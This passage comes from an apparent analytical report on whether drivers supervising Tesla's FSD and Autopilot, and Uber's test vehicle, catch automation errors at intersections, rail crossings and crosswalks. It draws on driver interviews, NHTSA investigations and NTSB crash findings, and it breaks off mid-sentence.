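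Several drivers described errors they had caught at intersections. One was following a vehicle that went through a very late yellow light, and took over when the light turned red and the Tesla didn't slow. Another was approaching a red light in a left-turn lane at 55 mph and believed the car was going to drive straight through. A third braked when the car kept going towards a stop sign.

Others overrode the system without knowing whether they needed to. One driver found that the car braked later than they would have, so they had to decide whether to wait or stop it themselves. They stopped it about 80% of the time, although they were "pretty sure it would stop". The timing calculations support taking over, but doing so produces many takeovers that researchers should not count as prevented crashes.

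The interviews offer some support for the intersection routine. One driver waiting to turn left across traffic kept a foot over the brake and needed to use it when the car suddenly started moving towards three oncoming vehicles. Some drivers learned where their car made mistakes and got ready at those places or drove through them by hand. Others turned the system off when they were tired because they found supervising it more demanding than driving.

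Drivers also took over because a passenger was frightened, because the car's hesitation embarrassed them, or because someone behind was getting impatient. Several pressed the accelerator to hurry the car through an intersection or roundabout. They may have checked less carefully why the car was hesitating when someone was waiting behind them.

The clearest account of an error at a crosswalk comes from a driver who was waiting to turn right while a woman waited to cross. The driver suspected that the car would turn into her path, and said that it did when the light turned green. Because the driver had predicted the error, they had a much better chance of stopping it than someone who was only watching the light. Another respondent refused to use the system on routes with many turns and pedestrians.

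These accounts show how people supervise the systems, but not how well they do it. Nordhoff and De Winter asked drivers about the times they took over, so the answers were unlikely to include errors the drivers never noticed. Frightening moments are also easier to remember than uneventful ones, and a driver who sincerely reports a near miss can still be wrong about what the car would have done. One respondent who intervened during a turn acknowledged having no way to know whether the car would have completed it.

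The sample is also unrepresentative. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited through Tesla forums and social media, and 91% of the respondents were men and 30% were engineers. Some tested the software as they drove, including one who let the car run a stop sign at 45 mph to see what it would do, something most owners presumably wouldn't do.

The age of the software also matters. One driver said they had never travelled much more than a kilometre without having to act, and another doubted that the system could run for ten minutes. These drivers stayed alert because they expected frequent errors, which is weak evidence that owners stay alert when their cars go for weeks without a serious mistake.

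Evidence on the opposite attitude, treating a Level 2 car as if it drove itself, is also mostly self-reported. Nordhoff and De Winter cite earlier research in which Tesla users drove with their hands off the wheel while not paying attention, tricked the steering sensor, or slept. Mueller and colleagues cite research suggesting that drivers do more of what they shouldn't when a Level 2 system is on, and believe this is safer than doing the same things while driving manually. Self-reports could understate such behaviour, because people may be reluctant to admit it to a researcher. But drivers who volunteer for interviews about Tesla's software may be more willing than most to experiment with it, which could make the behaviour look more common than it is.

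The one detailed account of a rail crossing comes from a rural road with a stop sign but no gates, lights or bells. The driver had stopped manually for a passing train and then switched on FSD Beta. The screen showed the train as a line of lorries. When the lorries disappeared from the display, the car began to accelerate normally towards the train, and the driver braked at once. Supervision was easy here because the car was stationary and the driver was already watching both the train and the screen. A driver whose car had approached the same crossing by itself would have had far less time to notice the train and see that the car wasn't slowing for it.

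## What complaints, road tests and defect investigations show

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation (PE25012) into traffic violations under Tesla's FSD, covering about 2.9 million cars. It began with 58 reports of incidents in which the system was on. Fourteen were crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash at a New Jersey stop sign with Tesla's driver assistance on.

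The reports reached NHTSA by different routes:

| Source | Reports | Reports of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints from owners | 44 | 3 |
| Tesla's crash reports and media reports | 14 | 11 |

A standing order from NHTSA requires carmakers to report certain crashes that happen with driver assistance on, so Tesla's reports are all about crashes. Owners mostly complained about incidents that didn't end in a crash. The 24% you get from 14 divided by 58 therefore mainly reflects how many reports came from each source, not the share of failures that drivers missed.

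### Errors at intersections

In 18 complaints and one media report, people alleged that the car didn't stop fully at a red light, didn't stay stopped, or displayed the wrong traffic signal. Tesla reported six crashes at red lights, four with injuries. Another 18 complaints and two crash reports concern cars that entered the opposing lanes or tried to turn the wrong way onto a road. Six complaints and four crash reports concern cars that went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane meant for going straight. Some reports fall into more than one group.

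Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA learned this partly from the state police, and thinks the problem may be repeatable. Something about the intersection, perhaps the position of its signals, probably caused the same error each time. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there, but gives no details. A driver passing through Joppa for the first time wouldn't have known to expect the error, and a fix at one intersection doesn't show that the system now works correctly at similar ones.

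By December 2025, the total had risen to 80 reports: 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). These reports may relate to the alleged defect but are not confirmed violations. Eighteen of the 22 new reports were complaints, and the investigation had been public for two months by then, so publicity may explain much of the increase.

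A complaint also records what the owner believes would have happened. In one of the 62 complaints, the owner of a new Model Y told NHTSA (2025) that FSD had "nearly caused a fatal accident" on a family trip. NHTSA would need data from the car to check how close it came to a fatal crash.

### Whether an attentive driver had time

NHTSA wants to know whether some of FSD's actions "forestall the driver's supervision when they are unexpectedly performed". It acknowledges that the driver is responsible either way, but being responsible doesn't give the driver more time to intervene.

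Whether the driver has enough time probably depends on the kind of error. An attentive driver has a good chance of stopping a car that moves off early from a red light, but has less time to correct a swerve into the opposing lane. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. If it accelerates sideways at 1 m/s², it reaches the line in about 1.3 seconds. That is the average reaction time in the recordings of manual driving, so the average driver would only start to correct the steering as the car crossed the line. Whether this causes a crash depends on the oncoming traffic. NHTSA found that in some of the reported incidents, the driver seemed to have had little notice or opportunity to intervene.

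In its December letter, NHTSA asked Tesla to judge, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened adequately. It also asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including what the system detected, planned and showed the driver, whether it classified the driver as attentive, and when the driver braked, steered or accelerated.

With these timelines, an investigator could measure the time budget in each crash without assuming a reaction time or braking rate, and could include failures in which nobody intervened. The timelines would still cover only incidents that Tesla knows about.

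NHTSA's definition of the alleged defect also includes a failure to give the driver accurate, timely indications of what the car is about to do. Tesla could respond with a clearer display, but that might not lead to more overrides. In Wang and colleagues' simulator study, showing drivers the car's planned path had no detectable effect on whether they took over.

### Tesla's response

Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. A week earlier, Tesla asked for more time because a keyword search had left 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). The search had picked out any record containing words that people might use to describe a violation, and Tesla said many were unrelated. Tesla also objected that answering three large requests from NHTSA in short succession was "unduly burdensome".

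NHTSA extended most of the deadlines to 23 February. In two further memos, it gave Tesla until 9 March to supply videos and vehicle data and until 13 April to describe its tests and software changes. The memos don't include Tesla's answer about attentive drivers, and NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by early December 2026.

The public may never see the full answer. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), Tesla asked for confidential treatment of an entire reply in a separate investigation of FSD in poor visibility, so there is no public version of that reply.

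### Rail crossings

In the December letter, NHTSA included rail-crossing violations in the alleged defect and asked Tesla to identify every incident at a rail crossing.

The best-described cases are all from drivers' accounts, videos or local officials:

| Case | What the car did | What the driver did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, video published in May 2024 | Drove through a crossing gate with a train approaching | Not stated | Car skidded off the road and missed the train |
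| Sinking Spring, Pennsylvania, June 2025 | Turned onto the tracks | Got out, as did both passengers | Train hit the empty car |
| North Texas, reported in September 2025 | Did not respond to flashing lights and descending gates | Braked hard | No collision reported |
| Reddit post, reported in September 2025 | Stopped on the tracks | Reversed into the gate behind | No collision with the train reported |
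| Near West Covina, California, March 2026 | Drove through a lowered gate at 23 mph | Braked at about the moment of impact | Car hit the gate |
| Texas, April 2026 | Moved off from a stop and through a lowered gate | Accelerated | Car cleared the tracks just before the train |
| August 2026 | Slowed, then continued towards the tracks | Braked | No collision |

In Sinking Spring, the car turned left at about 5:30 in the morning and went 40 to 50 feet (12 to 15 metres) along the railway. Even at 10 mph, that takes about three seconds, so the driver may have had time to brake sooner. The accounts don't explain why the car didn't stop earlier. All three people got out unhurt, according to 1340 WRAW's *Berks DA Urges Law Updates After Self-Driving Car Crash* (2025), and the train reportedly did little more than snap off a side mirror. The driver's supervision didn't keep the car off the tracks,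 but the three people avoided injury by getting out at once.

It isn't certain that FSD was driving. Electrek's *Tesla on ‘self-driving’ gets stuck on train track and hit by train* attributes the claim to the driver. Jalopnik's *Tesla In 'Self-Drive Mode' Hit By Train After Turning Onto Train Tracks* quotes the local fire commissioner as referring only to "self-drive mode", which could also mean Autopilot.

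In September 2025, NBC News published interviews with six drivers who had trouble at rail crossings, four of whom supplied videos. It also found seven other videos, the earliest from June 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025). In another video, from July 2025, a passenger in a Tesla robotaxi said the Tesla employee in the front seat had to intervene at a crossing.

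The North Texas driver told NBC that "it felt like" the car was going to run through the gates, so he slammed on the brakes. He can't know whether it would have stopped, but he was right not to wait and see. In the Reddit post, the car followed another vehicle onto the crossing on a green traffic light and stopped on the rails, and then the gates came down. Braking would have been useless by then, so the driver needed to override the system before the car reached the tracks. Baio also found owners who said their cars handled crossings well, and more people online seemed to praise FSD than to complain about it.

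Later that month, two US senators urged NHTSA to open a formal investigation of FSD at rail crossings. In their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2025), they cited the Ohio crash, in which the crossing signals flashed for several seconds before the car hit the gate. They also asked NHTSA to consider restricting FSD to the roads and weather it was designed for. NHTSA opened PE25012 eight days later, though its notice doesn't mention the letter.

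Electrek's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' drives through railroad crossing barriers in viral video* reports that the car drove through gates near West Covina that had just come down. At 23 mph, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 23 metres to stop, which the car covers in 2.2 seconds. Crossing lights must flash for at least three seconds before the gate starts to fall, so a driver who responded to them promptly had time to stop if they were visible and working properly. A driver who waited for the car to brake probably had too little room, because a normal stop at 3 m/s² would have begun only about 18 metres from the gate, less than the 23 metres needed.

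The Texas driver had stopped at a lowered gate and expected to wait at least a minute when the car set off. He said he needed "a full second" to react and then pressed the accelerator to the floor. The train passed less than two seconds after he crossed, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ crashed through railroad gate seconds before train* (2026).

Braking might have been safer. If a car sets off at 2 m/s² and the driver brakes hard after one second, it stops within about 1.3 metres. At twice that acceleration, it stops within about 3 metres, which would normally leave it short of the rails. But Electrek interprets the video as showing that he pressed the accelerator when the car was already crossing the tracks, and at that point accelerating was the right choice. The case supports keeping a foot over the brake while stopped at rail crossings as well as red lights.

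The driver said he had driven more than 40,000 miles with Tesla's driver assistance and that FSD had never failed him before, so he had little reason to expect the error. Only after he had braked on the far side did the car prompt him for a reason for disengaging. Pressing the accelerator doesn't switch FSD off, so a log of disengagements would probably record his takeover as happening after the danger had passed.

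The next day, Tesla began releasing version 14.3 of the software. In the release notes, it promised better handling of "rare and unusual objects extending, hanging, or leaning into the vehicle path". Some observers took this to include crossing gates, though Tesla didn't mention them.

According to Lambert, the car in the August case was running version 14.3.7, the newest available. It approached at only 9 mph while the lights flashed and the train's horn sounded. At that speed, the car can stop in about 7 metres, allowing 1.5 seconds for the driver to react, so an attentive driver had a good chance of stopping in time. But the car had slowed first, which could have led a less attentive driver to think it would stop. So Tesla's updates hadn't eliminated the problem, but this incident doesn't show whether they had made it rarer.

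Drivers avoided a train in most of these cases, but that doesn't mean they usually catch the error. Early, calm braking tends to go unreported because it produces no dramatic video and reporters have reason to choose frightening cases. Fatal failures also tend to be missing, since those drivers can't be interviewed. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

### Crosswalks and tests on the road

There is much less evidence about crosswalks. In its December letter, NHTSA grouped the alleged violations under red signals, opposing lanes, lane use and rail crossings. Failing to yield to a pedestrian at a crosswalk without a signal fits none of these groups well, although NHTSA has said it may consider other violations. Some of the cars that ran red lights presumably drove over a crosswalk, but the public documents don't record whether anyone was on it. They therefore can't show how often drivers catch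 errors at crosswalks.

Road tests could fill some of this gap. NHTSA's letter lists four media reports, including MotorTrend's year-long review of a Model Y and a Forbes test drive. Such drives can show that a failure happened, but neither the letter nor NHTSA's opening notice includes an independent count of interventions per mile.

Such a count would be useful only if the testers explained what they counted. A tester who brakes whenever in doubt could record dozens of interventions even if the system made no errors, while a more patient tester in the same car would record fewer but take more risk.

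Testing for rare errors also takes a long time. To be 95% confident that a car fails at fewer than one in 10,000 signalled intersections, testers would have to drive through about 30,000 without a failure, which would take 300 days at 100 a day. By Lambert's count, Tesla had released seven small updates to version 14.3 by late August, or about one every three weeks. At that rate, the car would go through more than a dozen versions during the test, and the result would describe a mixture of them.

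Testers would miss some errors. To count those, someone else would have to review video of every intersection and mark each error, whether or not the driver reacted. The drivers would also have to be ordinary owners, because a tester looking for failures is more alert than a commuter.

Crash counts have a similar weakness without the number of miles driven. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 Tesla crashes with driver assistance on in July 2026, the most in any month. FSD also had more users than ever, so the record doesn't show that the system or its drivers had become worse. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the miles driven with FSD on in each month, so it could calculate a rate of reported violations, but the rate of missed errors would still be unknown.

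The crash reports may be late or incomplete. NHTSA opened an audit after finding that Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). Redactions in the federal records also limit what outsiders can learn from them (Hill and Parkinson, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026).

### When the cameras can't see

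NHTSA's other main investigation of FSD is about whether the car warns the driver when glare, fog or dust impairs its cameras. It began in October 2024 as PE24031. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million cars, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

Some news reports confuse the two investigations. 凤凰网's *特斯拉车主拍下惊险一幕！FSD自动驾驶时无视红灯 差点撞向火车* (2026), a Chinese news article about the August rail-crossing case, describes the traffic-violation investigation as one step away from a recall. That description fits EA26002 instead. An engineering analysis is usually the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall, and typically takes up to 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. It doesn't always lead to a recall. Insurance Journal's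 *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed another Tesla investigation, into a remote driving feature, after the company updated the software.

EA26002 concerns the part of FSD that should detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and alert the driver. In the nine crashes that NHTSA has counted, one of them fatal, the system either didn't detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records showed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A driver who relied on the system's alerts would have had almost no time to respond.

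Tesla started work on an update to this part of the software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. According to NHTSA, Tesla has also said publicly that a new way of processing camera data eliminates the problem with glare. Transport Topics reported that Tesla did not immediately comment on the upgraded investigation when Bloomberg News asked.

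Another of Tesla's changes may have made the alert easier to miss. In 2024, the company changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). A driver who is watching the road, as the manual requires, is more likely to notice a chime than a yellow message on a screen. Tesla might have had a good reason, since drivers learn to ignore alarms that sound too often. NHTSA has asked why Tesla made the changes and whether it tested their effect on drivers.

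NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system was impaired, or even that they were responsible for intervening. It has asked Tesla about 15 public statements that could have misled drivers. When a user asked whether he could text while using FSD, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". In another post, Musk shared a video of a driver making espresso with FSD on. NHTSA has also asked Tesla to list every activity and hand position that it considers acceptable while supervising, which the owner's manual leaves partly unclear. Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result by early December.

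The public documents don't show whether any of the nine crashes happened at an intersection, a crosswalk or a rail crossing. The problem could arise at all three, because low sun can hide a traffic light or a pedestrian as easily as a vehicle ahead. Drivers can see glare, fog and dust and take over before the car prompts them, but condensation inside a camera's housing is harder to notice. Electrek warns that the system sometimes fails to detect it, and a driver looking through a clear windscreen has no reason to suspect that the camera's view is obscured.

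## What crash investigations show

Complaints and videos rarely record what the driver did in the last few seconds. Crash investigators can often recover that from the car, and they occasionally have video of the driver. The most detailed investigations come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that determines the probable cause of accidents. It can recommend changes but can't order a recall, and it doesn't assign legal fault.

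In some of the crashes below, the driver overrode the system too late or not at all. In others, the driver contributed to the crash by pressing the accelerator. For two more fatal crashes, Tesla has withheld the information that would show what the driver did.

### Two trucks in Florida

In 2016, near Williston, Florida, Joshua Brown's Model S was travelling at 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit, when an oncoming truck turned left across his side of the highway. The car hit the trailer and passed underneath it without braking. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), neither Autopilot nor the car's emergency braking was designed to respond to crossing traffic.

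The weather was clear, the road was straight and the sun was behind Brown. The NTSB calculated that the two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other after Brown's car came over a rise. NHTSA reconstructed the crash separately and concluded that the truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds. With the 1.5-second reaction time and 7 m/s² braking from the main timing example, a driver at 74 mph needs about 3.9 seconds of warning to stop in time, so even NHTSA's lower estimate leaves about three seconds to spare.

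Some of that time may have been of little use to Brown. A witness saw the Tesla come over the rise before the truck began its turn, and a truck in a turn lane is an ordinary sight. Brown had reason to react only once the truck started to cross, and neither estimate measures the time from that point. Still, the NTSB concluded that either driver had enough time to prevent the crash.

Brown's last recorded action was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before impact. He didn't brake or steer after that. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, during which the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. It displayed seven reminders to hold the wheel, six of which led to a chime, but the second, louder chime never sounded. He was therefore responding to the reminders while leaving the wheel alone for up to six minutes at a time. Investigators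 found no sign that he was using a phone or laptop, although damage made their examination of the phone and one laptop inconclusive.

The other crash, in Delray Beach in March 2019, unfolded much more quickly. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a Model 3 driver on his daily route to work who switched on Autosteer 9.9 seconds before the crash. The car detected no force on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. A truck rolled past a stop sign and crossed the highway at about 11 mph. Neither the driver nor the car braked, and the car hit the trailer at 69 mph.

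The driver had less time than Brown. A security camera showed another car passing in front of the truck about four seconds before the crash, and the truck started across only after that. At 69 mph, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs 3.7 seconds of warning to stop in time. One who takes 2.2 seconds would still hit the trailer, but at about 30 mph. It was also just before dawn on a road without street lighting, though the trailer had lights and reflective tape. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action. That seems right if evasive action includes steering or slowing, but a driver trying to stop completely would have had almost no time to spare.

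Attention reminders couldn't have helped the driver. At that speed, the first reminder to hold the wheel would have come after about 25 seconds, and Autosteer was on for less than ten. His wife had described him as vigilant when he used Autopilot, and he may well have been on other days.

The NTSB attributed both crashes to nearly the same causes, a truck driver who failed to give way and a car driver who was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation. The evidence for inattention is indirect. In Delray Beach, the car's eight cameras all faced outwards, so investigators couldn't see where the driver was looking. They inferred that he was inattentive because he didn't respond and the car detected no force on the wheel. But after the Williston crash, the NTSB had concluded that force on the wheel is a poor measure of attention. The car's data would look the same if the driver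 had been looking straight at the truck and expecting the car to brake, like the drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track.

In both crashes, the NTSB also blamed a design that let drivers disengage from driving. The software allowed Autosteer on both roads, although the manual restricted its use on roads with cross traffic. Tesla told the NTSB that the driver decides where Autopilot is acceptable and that it is safe on such roads if the driver stays attentive. Today's city-street systems are meant to handle cross traffic, so they should fail to detect trucks less often, though that may also make drivers more complacent.

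### The safety driver in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle, a Volvo with the company's experimental automated driving system, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle had a safety driver, who was paid and trained to watch the road and take over in an emergency. A camera was filming the driver, so investigators could see where she was looking.

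According to the NTSB, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. Her longest glance of the trip, 26.5 seconds, came on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash. She told investigators that she had been using the vehicle's tablet, but it recorded no interaction near the time of the crash. Streaming records showed that her phone was playing a television programme throughout the trip.

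| Time | Automated driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s before impact | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 s before | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s before | Keeps changing the classification and doesn't predict that she will cross its path | Looking down |
| 1.2 s before | Identifies an emergency, then holds off braking for one second without an alert | Looking down |
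| About 1 s before | Still holding off braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 s before | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s before | Still engaged until she steers | Begins steering left |
| Impact, at 39 mph | Disengaged | Steering |
| 0.7 s after | Disengaged | Brakes |

Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It expected the safety driver to deal with emergencies. But the system didn't alert her when the delay began, so this depended on her already watching the road.

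The safety driver had a clear line of sight to the pedestrian from at least 5.6 seconds before impact. The police later recreated the scene at night, and an officer driving the same vehicle could see a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet (194 metres) away. That officer was driving at 5 mph and knew where to look, so the test overstates how far away a driver would normally notice a pedestrian. Investigators estimated that an alert safety driver would have had two to four seconds to detect and avoid the pedestrian, according to KVIA's report on the NTSB's public meeting.

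A driver at 44 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 2.9 seconds' notice to stop, so four seconds would be enough but two would not. With two seconds' notice, the car would still be travelling at about 35 mph when it reached the pedestrian's position, although even a short delay might have let her get out of the way. The NTSB concluded that an attentive safety driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

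Earlier on the same trip, the system had alerted the safety driver that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later. She missed the later failure, which came without an alert. This is only one driver, but it illustrates why a good record of answering alerts doesn't prove that the driver is supervising.

The Uber safety driver had completed the route 73 times with the system on and had received a reward for her performance. Uber's rules required safety drivers to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, as the routine for intersections does, but that saves no time for a driver who is looking at a phone. Uber had video of its safety drivers but rarely checked it. The company had also recently stopped putting a second person in the car.

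The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the death, but Uber's design switched it off whenever the experimental system was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in the pedestrian's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Emergency braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of the 20 simulations. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph. A human driver would have had to notice her about 2.9 seconds before impact to start braking as early as the Volvo's system.

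The pedestrian was crossing between intersections, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk, and Uber's software wasn't designed to expect people to cross there. The crash is therefore only indirect evidence about crosswalks. A driver could just as easily be looking at a phone while approaching a crosswalk, but a system might recognise a person there sooner.

### Hundreds of Autopilot crashes

NHTSA's investigation EA22002 shows that late or absent reactions were common in Autopilot crashes. NHTSA closed it in April 2024, after Tesla had recalled the cars to strengthen driver monitoring. It reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, for instance because the data were insufficient or another vehicle was at fault. It sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

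| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle, and an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity | 211 |
| The car left the road on a slippery surface | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver had accidentally switched Autosteer off | 111 |

In 59 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those for at least ten. In most of the crashes for which NHTSA analysed the driver's response, the driver braked or steered less than a second before impact or not at all.

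On the assumptions used for Williston, five seconds is enough to stop from 74 mph with about a second to spare, so the drivers in these crashes generally had enough time. Faster reactions or stronger braking would have done little for a driver who never reacted, but noticing the hazard, or realising that the car wasn't going to deal with it, could have helped a lot.

Investigators judge how long a hazard was visible after the crash, though, when they know which object the car is about to hit and can trace it back through the video to the first frame in which it appears. The driver had to pick it out from everything else on the road and realise that the car hadn't responded to it. A parked vehicle 200 metres ahead isn't obviously a hazard while the car still has plenty of time to slow down. In some of the 59 crashes, the driver therefore probably had less time to react than the visible time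 suggests. This seems unlikely to explain all 19 of the ten-second cases.

NHTSA sorted the crashes by what the car hit or how it left the road, not by whether they happened at an intersection, crosswalk or rail crossing. Autopilot was also mainly a highway system. The figures are good evidence that drivers can fail to use several seconds of warning, but they don't show how often this happens on city streets.

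### When the driver's input makes things worse

The 111 crashes in which drivers switched off Autosteer, apparently by accident, are a different kind of failure. These drivers overrode the system but then didn't steer, possibly because they thought the car was still steering. An override helps only if the driver knows it has happened and takes over what the system has stopped doing.

Pressing the accelerator creates a related problem, because the system stays on. On 19 June 2026, a Model 3 in Katy, Texas, reached the end of a residential street where drivers have to turn right, but it went straight into a house and killed a woman inside. According to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged FSD and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and the car was going more than 70 mph when it crashed, on a street with a 30 mph limit.

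The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (Condon, 2026). That may be true, but it doesn't mean that the software chose the speed. The article's headline also goes too far in stating that a human was steering, because the NTSB's preliminary finding is about the accelerator and doesn't identify who or what was steering as the car reached the junction.

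The NTSB also hasn't explained why the driver pressed the accelerator. He may have mistaken it for the brake. He probably pressed it for more than a moment, because if the car was travelling at 30 mph and accelerated at 5 m/s², it needed about 3.6 seconds to reach 70 mph. The NTSB hasn't yet determined a probable cause, and NHTSA is investigating the crash separately.

In April 2019, near Key Largo, Florida, a man driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on dropped his phone and reached for it while his foot was on the accelerator. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light, went straight through a T-intersection at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed a 22-year-old woman standing beside the SUV and seriously injured her companion.

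Tesla argued that the driver alone was responsible because his foot had overridden the car's speed control. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and had led them to expect too much of it. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

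The jury's percentages are a judgement about responsibility, so they don't mean that a better-designed system would have prevented a third of such crashes. In 2019, Tesla's cars couldn't yet respond to stop signs, so the car would probably have entered the intersection even if the driver hadn't been pressing the accelerator. It might have been going more slowly, or it might have braked for the SUV, but the verdict doesn't establish either.

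A driver can easily overlook this kind of override. While the driver's foot rests on the accelerator, the car may no longer brake for obstacles, but it keeps steering smoothly and seems to be driving itself.

Resting the right foot over the brake, as the routine for intersections recommends, would prevent the Key Largo version of this mistake. It might also reduce the risk of hitting the wrong pedal in a panic, though none of these investigations tested that. Accelerating can still be the right choice if the car is already on a rail crossing.

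A deliberate, well-timed override can also cause damage. Before the Tempe crash, one of Uber's safety drivers hit a parked car after taking control to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had strayed into the test car's lane. This was probably a good outcome, because a head-on collision would have been worse, but it would count as a failure of supervision in a simple tally of crashes.

### Two crashes with the details withheld

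In Tesla's crash reports to NHTSA, driver assistance counts as on if it was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) explains how Electrek has been matching these reports to fatal crashes in the local news. The public versions give the town, month, time, vehicle and speed, which is often enough to identify a crash. But Tesla redacts the description of what happened, the software version, and whether the system was supposed to work on that road. It has redacted the description in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs.

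One of the matches is a crash in Batavia, Illinois, on 25 March 2026. A Tesla Model Y was turning left across a main road at 24 mph when it hit an oncoming pickup that had the right of way. The crash killed Maggie Espinosa, a passenger in the Tesla, and injured three others, including the Tesla's driver. *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's filing lists the system as "Verified Engaged" and states that the company has data and video from the car.

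Lambert infers that the system was probably FSD, because basic Autopilot can't turn left at an intersection. That is reasonable if the system made the turn, but a driver using Autopilot could have taken over within the 30 seconds and turned by hand. At 24 mph, a car covers more than 300 metres in that time. Lambert notes that the filing doesn't show whether the software or the driver made the turn, or that FSD was at fault.

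If FSD did make the turn, the driver may have had very little time to react. If the car was already travelling at 24 mph when it began to cross, and the pickup's lane was 10 metres away, it would have reached that lane in 0.9 seconds, less than the average driver's reaction time. The driver would have had to judge the gap in traffic and brake before the car began to cross. If the car started slowly or paused partway through the turn, the driver could have had much more time. Tesla's video would probably show which happened.

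In the other crash, on 6 July 2025, a 2019 Model 3 passed a stop sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, and hit a Honda Civic that was turning left. The Civic's driver, 82-year-old Stephen Field, died. Local news reports described the crash as an ordinary failure to stop and didn't mention driver assistance, according to Lambert. Tesla again listed the system as "Verified Engaged" and redacted the same three fields.

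It is harder to tell which system was on in this case. Electrek thinks it was probably FSD, because stopping at signs is one of FSD's functions. But 凤凰网's *特斯拉Model 3酿致命车祸* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's article, adds that basic Autopilot has driven through intersections before, when drivers used it on roads it wasn't meant for. Failing to react to a stop sign is therefore consistent with either system.

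If the car was using basic Autopilot, the driver always had to stop for the sign, and failing to do so would have been a misunderstanding or a lapse of attention. If it was using FSD, the car would normally have stopped, and the driver would have had to notice that this time it wasn't slowing. These mistakes call for different remedies. A carmaker could prevent the first by blocking Autopilot on roads with stop signs, but blocking FSD there would defeat the purpose of a system meant for city streets.

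For both crashes, the public record also leaves out whether the driver was watching the road, whether the car gave a warning, and whether the driver braked or steered before impact. Neither "Verified Engaged" nor the redactions indicate whether the software caused the crash. Police and prosecutors may eventually release more, but the number of such cases is growing faster than the information about them. Hill and Parkinson report that the matching had identified three more fatal crashes by November 2026.

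### Why crash files can't show how often supervision works

The NTSB's crash files include only crashes that the driver didn't prevent. If an attentive driver brakes in time for a crossing truck, the NTSB has nothing to investigate. The files therefore make human supervision look less effective than it is, by an unknown amount.

Suppose a system fails to respond to 10,000 hazards, each visible for ten seconds. If drivers catch 99% of these failures, there are 100 crashes. If they catch only 90%, there are 1,000. In both cases, investigators would find that every driver who crashed had ten seconds to respond but braked too late or not at all, even though drivers in the second case missed ten times as many failures.

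What researchers need is:

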